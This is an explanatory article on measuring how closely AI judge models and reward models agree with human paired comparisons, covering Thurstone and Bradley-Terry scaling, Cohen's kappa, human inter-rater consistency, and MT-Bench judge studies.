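# How Well AI Judgements of Quality Match Human Comparisons

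## What it means for a model's judgement to match people's

A paired comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. In the 1920s, psychologists collected such judgements from people about handwriting, children's drawings and the heaviness of small weights. AI developers now also collect them from language models, asking which of two answers, stories or research plans is better. They use these judgements to rank other models, train them and guide decisions. The usual test of a model's judgement is whether people would have made the same one, but this involves several different tests.

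Suppose ten readers compare two openings for a story about a man who goes back to his childhood home.

> A. The key still stuck. Someone had moved the clock to the other wall, and the pale circle it had left behind was the one thing he recognised.

> B. He felt a wave of sadness as he stepped into the house where he had grown up. So much had changed, and yet so much was still the same.

Seven readers prefer A and three prefer B. A language model also picks A, and estimates a 90% chance that a reader would agree.

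The model chose A, as did seven of the ten people, and no other choice could have matched more of them. How to read a figure like 70% agreement therefore depends a good deal on the human baseline, which is how often people agree with one another. The model's confidence was less accurate than its choice. The preference share for A, meaning the proportion of this group who prefer it, was 70%, and the model's figure was 20 points too high. One pair shows little about how accurate the model's confidence is in general, so researchers check calibration over many pairs. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain.

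The model may have chosen A by assessing what the clock adds to the scene. Or it may have learned from its training text that readers of fiction tend to mark down stock phrases like "a wave of sadness", and predicted their verdict from the phrase alone. Both methods lead to A, and if the shortcut works for these ten readers, counting matches won't show that the model used it.

### Why compare instead of scoring

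The ten readers could have given each opening a mark out of ten, but *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains that people need careful training before a 7 means the same thing to all of them. Even after training, the scale can drift between people, and within one person from day to day. A strict reader may give a 6 to an opening that a generous reader would give an 8, yet both can say which of two openings they prefer.

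In theory, scores should provide more information than comparisons. A mark out of 100 has about a hundred possible values, while a comparison has two. Researchers can also convert a set of scores into comparisons, but they can't recover the scores from a single comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

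| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
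| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons were more accurate than scores every time. The most striking result was for distances, where workers who gave numerical estimates ordered the pairs of cities hardly better than chance. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If people did, sorting their scores would be as accurate as asking them to compare.

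Comparing's advantage is smaller, though, on the tasks most like judging prose. Taglines and search results have no right answers, so "error" in those two rows is how often workers disagreed with one another. For taglines the difference is two points, and comparing mainly saved time.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. Comparing every pair among ten stories takes 45 judgements. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it can't show that both items are bad. Shah and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of observations, comparing gives better estimates than scoring only when its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scoring. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. That is sensible for judging distances between cities but not much help for short stories, whose quality has no known answer.

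### From varying impressions to a scale

People's verdicts vary, and any method that turns comparisons into measurements needs some account of why. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that still underlies most of the field. He began with the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always choose the same one. In his account, each look at a specimen produces an impression of its excellence, and these impressions fluctuate around a most common value. The person chooses whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The choice almost never reverses when the specimens' usual impressions are far apart, and reverses more often the closer they are, so the proportion of times one specimen wins measures the distance between them.

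In symbols, Thurstone's law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two items' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much impressions of each item fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. x₁₂ is the proportion of wins converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. Thurstone listed five cases, each simpler than the last. In the simplest, Case V, impressions of every item fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance is 1.414 times x₁₂, measured in units of a single item's fluctuation. For the two story openings, a 70% share gives x₁₂ = 0.52 and a distance of about 0.74.

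Thurstone wrote his law of comparative judgement for one observer who judges each pair many times and may not answer "equal". Applying it to a group whose members judge each pair once requires an extra assumption, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. That exception matters a great deal for judgements of taste. A vote of seven to three for A could come from ten readers who each choose A about 70% of the time, or from seven who always choose A and three who always choose B. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people again.

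Most work on AI uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952; Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1928. Each item gets a score, here *a* and *b*, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A scores 0.8 more than B, A should win about 69% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 1/1.449 ≈ 0.69. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In practice, researchers usually start with the verdicts and find the scores that make those verdicts most probable. A 7–3 split on its own corresponds to a difference of 0.85.

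A model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other items' scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from Thurstone's model with a small change in the noise. Suppose each impression arises from many small stimuli. Thurstone's version results if the impression is their average, which follows a bell curve, and Bradley–Terry results if the impression is the strongest of them. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well.

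This is a scale, and more than a way of storing percentages, because it predicts the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6 and should beat it 83% of the time, which a researcher can check. Looking back on his own work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but valued it because it allowed tests of internal consistency.

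The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single scale underlies the verdicts, and so that preferences do not run in a circle. Tests of this assumption sometimes fail. For example, three readers might judge three stories by different criteria. One cares most about plot and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares about style and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants to laugh and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To reproduce those majorities, the model would need scores with *a* greater than *b*, *b* greater than *c*, and *c* greater than *a*, which is impossible. It fits these preferences best by giving all three stories the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, but every pair splits two to one. Each reader's ranking is consistent, and the circle appears only when the rankings are pooled.

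A circle in a few verdicts doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because comparing each pair of three equally good stories once produces a circle by chance a quarter of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a circle and its reverse are equally likely. In the example, if a reader is chosen at random for each pair, the circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) has a probability of 8 in 27 and its reverse 1 in 27, which the model rules out.

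### Judge models and reward models

A judge model is a language model used to compare or score the quality of items. It is usually a general-purpose model with no special training for the job, and its prompt contains the two items and an instruction to choose, which is how *RightDiff* (2026) describes this family of evaluators. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented commercial deployments of such judges.

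A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give each item a single quality score. Engineers typically build one by replacing the part of a trained language model that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. Training then raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the two scores into a predicted probability of that preference. Engineers mainly use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots towards answers people like. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective, because the chatbot learns from its scores and not directly from human preferences. Reward models and judge models have become harder to tell apart. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes reward models that output a number from "generative"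 ones, which write out their preference in words and so behave much like judge models with extra training.

A reward model that scores one item at a time cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and its ranking cannot depend on which item came first. Both can happen with a judge model that reads the two items together. However, *Lecture 8*, one of the lectures that go with Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the things that training reduces to one number, and warns that human preferences on complex matters may not form a consistent order at all. If a reward model learned from one reader who cares about plot, another who cares about style and a third who wants to laugh, its single score could not show how they disagreed.

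### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which two judges pick the same item. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Martin Bland gives the example of an observer who says "no" to everything. If a colleague says "no" to 80 of 100 cases, the two agree 80% of the time, even if the first observer examined none of the cases.

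Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Write p for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement two judges would reach by chance, if each kept to their usual proportion of As and Bs but chose without regard to the items. Then

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the amount of agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0, which is the score Bland's naysayer gets.

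Here are 100 comparisons in which two judges agree on 80, worked for two situations.

| | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge picks A half the time | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Each judge picks A 80% of the time | 70 | 10 | 20 | 68% | 0.38 |

In the first row, two judges tossing coins would agree half the time, which gives (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second, both would pick A by chance in 0.8 × 0.8 of cases and B in 0.2 × 0.2, for a total of 0.68, which gives (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. On a scale of verbal labels that Bland reproduces only as a rough guide, the first result is "moderate" agreement and the second is "fair".

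Kappa depends on what "A" stands for. If A is the item shown first and the order is shuffled, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. If A is the output of a new system that usually wins, the same verdicts on the same pairs can fall in the second row. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if both studies assign the labels in the same way.

A lower kappa does not always mean worse judges. Bland considers two observers who are each right 90% of the time. By his formula, their kappa is 0.64 when the true answer is "yes" in half the cases, but 0.39 when it is "yes" in 90% of them, even though the observers are just as accurate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this as the kappa paradox.

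Two judges can have similar raw agreement with people but quite different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared several judge models with the majority verdict of three experts on each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on 75.3% and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, presumably because Gemini's verdicts leaned more heavily towards the option the experts also favoured. With only 100 samples, Bland's formula for the standard error leaves each kappa uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, which is too much to say with confidence which model is the better judge.

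Ties complicate both measures. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They warn that a judge with "85% agreement" there has a kappa of only about 0.48. The warning is useful, but they wrongly explain the gap by saying that evenly balanced labels raise chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that lopsided labels raise it. When 95% of items belong to one category, two coders agree 90.5% of the time by chance. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would mean a kappa above 0.7. Ties are a likelier cause of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called even and the kappa apparently includes them.

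A judge model that never calls a tie is wrong on every pair that people call a tie, however well it judges the others. *LLMAdBench* (2026) let eight judge models answer A, B or tie. It reports tie rates alongside its agreement figures because large differences in how readily the models call ties shift both raw agreement and kappa.

### Similar judgements and correct ones

Unlike judgements of weight, which can be checked with a balance, judgements of excellence in handwriting have no objective standard. *Three Psychophysical Laws* therefore describes the percentages used in Thurstone's law as "merely proportions of similar judgments", none of which can be called correct. A judge model's agreement with readers likewise measures how similar its judgements are to theirs, not whether they are correct.

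A model can match people's preferences well and still be poor at identifying correct answers. Besides MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues used JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively right instead of which one people liked. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching preferences on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench it ranked twentieth, with a kappa of 0.28, while the best judge reached 0.88. The items also differ in difficulty, so the change from preference to correctness does not explain the whole drop. Even so, Llama's record on preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing it to judge correctness.

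Artstein and Poesio illustrate the general point with witnesses to an event. If the witnesses contradict each other, somebody is wrong or the question was a bad one, so they must agree to some extent before we can trust any of them. But witnesses may also agree because they share a prejudice, and a model that has learned from human text and human votes may well share people's prejudices.

Disagreement is not always error either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items in judging tasks have more than one correct rating because the instructions can be interpreted in more than one way. It notes that paired comparisons of chatbot answers have the same problem. The three readers who chose opening B may have taken "better" to mean easier to follow, and the other seven may have taken it to mean more vivid. In that case all ten were right, and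 the model's choice of A reflected only one meaning of the word.

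## How far people agree with one another and with themselves

A seven-to-three vote for A could come from torn readers, who each pick A about 70% of the time, or from settled readers, who never change their answer. Asking the same people twice shows which. Suppose a large group judges the same pair again after forgetting their first answers. Torn readers would repeat their own verdict only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while settled readers would always repeat it. Two different readers would agree 58% of the time in either group, so agreement between people can't distinguish inconsistent judgement from stable differences in taste.

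### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, used repeated ratings to test psychologists' common claim that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. The claim rested on a misread statistic. Average ratings from many judges are very reliable, meaning that a second panel of the same size would produce almost the same averages, but a large enough panel produces reliable averages even if its members hardly agree. Hönekopp calculates that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 with one another (where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one) would give averages with a reliability of 0.90.

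In each of three experiments, judges rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order. Shared taste appears as differences between the faces' average ratings. Private taste and noise both move a judge's rating away from the average, and the second round is needed to tell them apart. If most people give a face a 5, a judge who gives it a 7 both times has a private taste for it. If the judge gives it a 7 one week and a 5 the next, the difference is noise.

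| Faces | Judges | Correlation with own earlier ratings | Correlation with another judge | Private taste as a share of all taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, all white | 31, all white | 0.74 | 0.39–0.40 | 49% |
| 60, Asian, Black and white | 31, Asian, Black and white | 0.72 | 0.31–0.34 | 56% |
| 54, all white | 100 students | 0.73 | 0.42–0.43 | 44% |

Private and shared taste were about equally strong. The last column leaves out noise and how generous each judge was overall. A judge who gives everyone low marks may use the scale differently or may really find fewer people attractive. If generosity counts as taste, the private share rises to between 57% and 65%.

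These shares depend heavily on which faces are in the set. When Hönekopp reanalysed the data separately for faces with middling average ratings and faces at the two extremes, private taste made up 84% of taste for the middling faces and 35% for the extremes. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but the middling faces differed little in average attractiveness, so shared taste made up less of the total. The same should hold for answers or stories. People should agree more often about a good answer and a bad one than about two good answers, so comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another is fair only if both are measured on the same set of pairs.

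Later work supports the even split for attractiveness but not for every judgement of a face. Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer, who ran an online test that drew over 35,000 visitors, also estimated about 50% agreement, according to Medical News Today. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judging how masculine or feminine a face was agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.87. For dominance the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, so personal taste could play a much larger part. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found more shared variation for directly visible qualities such as masculinity than for trustworthiness, and more when the faces were more diverse.

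### Faces and landscapes, buildings and art

How much people agree about faces may be a poor guide to how much they agree about things people make. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured preferences for faces, landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants rated how pleasing the images were in one task, and in another pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In both tasks, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

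Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, puts agreement at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These figures appear to be based on correlations, for which unrelated tastes would score about zero. They can't be shares of paired comparisons, since people choosing at random would agree on half of those.

Participants were about as consistent with themselves in every category, so noise does not explain the difference. Their opinions about art were stable but differed from person to person. In a second experiment, the same people judged landscapes and the outsides of buildings, and they again agreed more about landscapes.

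Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people's behaviour in similar ways, while people draw on their own experience to judge art and architecture. This is plausible but far from established. The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* is consistent with a role for experience, since relatives' ratings of images were only slightly more alike than strangers'.

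The distinction between natural and human-made things also looks too simple. *On the beauty of vases* reports a correlation of 0.64 between each participant's ratings and the average of everyone else's. This is higher than the correlation between two people would be, because an average contains less noise and private taste than one person's ratings. In a large group, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41 between two people (0.64²). That is still about what Hönekopp found for faces, even though vases are human-made. People may agree more about simple shapes than about what a picture shows or means, in which case agreement about short stories would be closer to agreement about paintings than about vases.

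### The same wine, three times

Some people are less consistent with themselves than Hönekopp's judges were. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of wine judges from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them, and between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. Only about 10% kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

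Medals make the inconsistency look somewhat worse than it is. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an international standard in which silver starts at 85 points and gold at 90, so a judge who moves from 89 to 90 changes the medal with a single point. Bodington also notes that aeration, temperature and a tired palate can make samples of the same wine taste different. Some judges may therefore have reported a real difference between glasses.

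Later studies contradict the popular conclusion that wine judging is random, though they do not overturn Hodgson's result. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) examined 54 judges and 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues', but about 10% of judges were indistinguishable from people assigning ratings at random. In data from 2019, correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

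In *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings*, Bodington (2024) treats each rating as one draw from a range of ratings that the judge might have given that wine. This is close to Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions. In *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, Bodington (2017) points out that competitions base awards on a single draw, and that awards based on judges' average ratings would be different.

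### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its own decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger repeat from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a paper had a second committee.

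| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of papers, yet a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Both are true because two committees that reject most submissions will often reject the same ones. Raw agreement in 2021 was 77%, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.35. In these figures, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews count as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

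The committees agreed least about which papers were the very best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, came from opinions particular to individual reviewers. This resembles Hönekopp's even split but measures something different, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice and the "subjective" half therefore mixes stable private views with noise.

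There is little sign that reviewing has become less consistent since 2014. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evident change between 2014 and 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used scores on 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate how often a second committee would have changed the decision. The estimates were 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They are probably a little low, because the main version of the method gives 21.9% for the conditions of the 2021 experiment, where the real figure was 26.6%.

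### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

The rate at which people agree with one another is the obvious standard for a judge model, but a model can exceed it. Suppose again that 70% of a large group prefer A. Two people chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both pick B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

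If 70% of people pick A and 30% pick B, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks A agrees with 70% of people. The model scores 12 points above human agreement, but it judges no better than any person who picked A, since those people also agree with 70% of the group. The human figure is lower because it includes people who picked B, each of whom agrees with only 30%. A model that imitated a random person perfectly, by picking A 70% of the time, would also score 58%. That is lower than the score of the model that always picks A, even though the imitating model would reproduce the variation among people more faithfully.

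The size of the gap depends on where the labels come from. The human baseline is how often people who did not supply the labels agree with them.

| Source of the label | Human baseline | Model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 58% | 70% |
| Majority of three random people | 61% | 78% |
| Majority of the whole group | 70% | 100% |

Figures from different rows are not directly comparable. If a model matches the majority of three experts 65% of the time, and two experts agree with each other 60% of the time, this does not show that the model does better than an expert. Showing that would require knowing how often a fourth expert matches the same majority.

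Two sets of pairs can have the same average agreement between people but different limits on how well a model can do. If every pair splits people 70 to 30, two people agree 58% of the time, and the best possible model matches 70% of verdicts. If people are instead unanimous on 16 pairs out of 100 and evenly divided on the other 84, they still agree 58% of the time (16 pairs plus half of 84). But a model that gives one answer per pair can then match at most 58% of verdicts, because either answer to a divided pair matches only half the group. To find the limit, researchers need several people's verdicts on each pair, so that they can estimate how opinion divides on it.

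The 70% limit applies only to a model that gives everyone the same answer. If 70% of readers always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, a model that knew each reader's taste could predict every verdict, and it could in principle learn those tastes from enough of each reader's past choices. If instead every reader is undecided and picks A at random 70% of the time, knowing them individually would not help.

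### Carelessness, missing information and different values

People disagree for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

Repeat ratings help when judges are careless, or when they try their best but still waver, because averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions. In Hönekopp's experiments, a single rating correlated at about 0.73 with the same judge's rating a week later. Averaging each judge's two ratings raised the typical reliability to between 0.85 and 0.89. Repeats can also expose judges like the tenth of judges in Bodington's competition whose ratings looked random. But a reviewer who has missed an error in a proof will probably miss it again on a second reading.

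When reviewers disagree because some of them lack information, they need to discuss the paper. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed some of the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work. Voting handles such cases badly. If one reviewer in four finds the error, the majority is wrong, and adding reviewers who miss it makes the majority larger.

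But discussion has a poor record of bringing separate groups into agreement. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterwards. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. People in a discussion can share only facts that at least one of them knows, and social pressure can also make them agree. Huang cites evidence that reviewers move their scores towards those of their co-reviewers, which makes a committee look more certain than its members initially were.

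Seeing the other side's reasons didn't change many minds either. In the same survey, people called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and said that the other committee was right in only 7%. The people who replied may have been unusually diligent, and opinions are hard to give up, but some of the disagreement was probably about what makes a paper valuable. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that even co-authors, who know their own papers better than any reviewer does, disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

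When people know the same facts but weigh them differently, the best response is to report the share who prefer each option. More ratings would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it, and pressing the group to agree would hide it. Cortes and Lawrence make a related argument for some inconsistency between committees. If all committees made the same mistake, they would reject the same kind of paper every time, whereas such a paper has a chance when committees differ.

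A preference share should come with a description of the people who were asked. In Hönekopp's mixed group, judges rated faces of their own race slightly higher than other judges did, with averages of 3.5 and 3.3. Albohn and colleagues found that a judge's age was the best predictor of private variation in their data. If three of the ten readers still prefer opening B after rereading both and hearing the case for A, a record that 70% preferred A, with a note of who the readers were, includes the disagreement that the label "A is better" leaves out.

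## Tests against people's votes on chatbot answers

The claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time dates from 2023. Chatbots had become hard to grade automatically because many user requests had no single right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human voters.

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 of the first 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own question to two unnamed chatbots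 and vote for the better reply.

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The first agreement rate includes ties as a third possible verdict, and the second covers only pairs that neither GPT-4 nor the human voter called a tie.

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench first answers | 63% | 81% |
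| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench follow-ups | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench follow-ups | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The well-known figure comes from the right-hand column. For first answers on MT-Bench, that column leaves out 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4's judgements and people's.

Leaving out ties also raises the agreement rate of a judge that often calls ties. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with people 83% and 84% of the time when ties were left out, close to GPT-4's 87%. But only about half of their comparisons with people remained, compared with 63% of GPT-4's, and with ties counted they agreed with people just 54% and 53% of the time. Some of their ties were cases where the judge reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Leaving out ties can therefore exclude many of the worst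 verdicts of a judge that is strongly affected by answer order.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% between two people, but a model can score higher without being a better judge, because siding with the majority matches more votes than a randomly chosen voter would. If two people agree 81% of the time, the best possible model would match between 81% and 89% of votes, depending on how much the split in opinion varies across pairs of answers. GPT-4 was near that limit, at least on the pairs that remained.

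When a vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's judgement, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out things the voters had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive.

### Twenty-one judges and three protocols

Norman and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs, using 21 models from nine companies. Every judge received the same instructions. They set the models' randomness to zero and, where they could, switched off or reduced the reasoning that some models do before answering. The results may therefore not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

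The researchers used separate protocols to test agreement, consistency and bias. For agreement, each judge gave one verdict per pair, which the researchers compared with the human label. This test used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the 350 items of JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For consistency, 17 of the judges saw the same pairs three to five times, in both orders. For bias, all 21 judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and the researchers also checked whether verdicts were related to answer length.

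Seven of the judges show the range of results. Repeatability here measures how well a judge agrees with its own earlier verdicts, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa, JudgeBench (rank) | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdict changes with order, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.977 | 3.5% |
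| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.958 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.916 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.954 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.988 | 12.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.888 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.992 | 18.9% |

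Norman and colleagues report that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but their full table shows Llama falling 15. Rank changes exaggerate some of the differences because the judges were so close together on MT-Bench. The eleven judges from sixth to sixteenth place had kappas within 0.03 of one another, which is about the sampling error of a single kappa with this many comparisons. If Llama's kappa on MT-Bench had been 0.03 lower, it would have ranked about fifteenth instead of fifth. But crowding doesn't explain its low kappa on JudgeBench, because the judges' kappas there ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

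Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, giving almost the same verdicts every time it saw a pair in the same order. But it also had one of the worst order effects, with swapping the answers changing its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly, changing its verdict on 12% and 22%. Both models clearly favoured one position. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict nearly as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its changes went in both directions, and its repeated verdicts varied more. Repeating a question in the same order would therefore reveal some of Minimax's inconsistency but hardly any of Qwen's.

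Even a judge with no order effect can give consistent but wrong scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score each of 300 answers three times. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated with the average of nine people's scores at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97, so human disagreement can't explain the poor match.

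The check on length gave a better result. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between the answers was no more than about 0.01 for any judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list they already contained, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded versions 91% of the time. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that judges no longer favour longer answers, because they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

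### What the fall from raw agreement to kappa means

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and take it as a sign that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad. They are partly right, but the gap reflects both the correction for chance and ties in the human votes, which raw agreement leaves out and kappa apparently includes.

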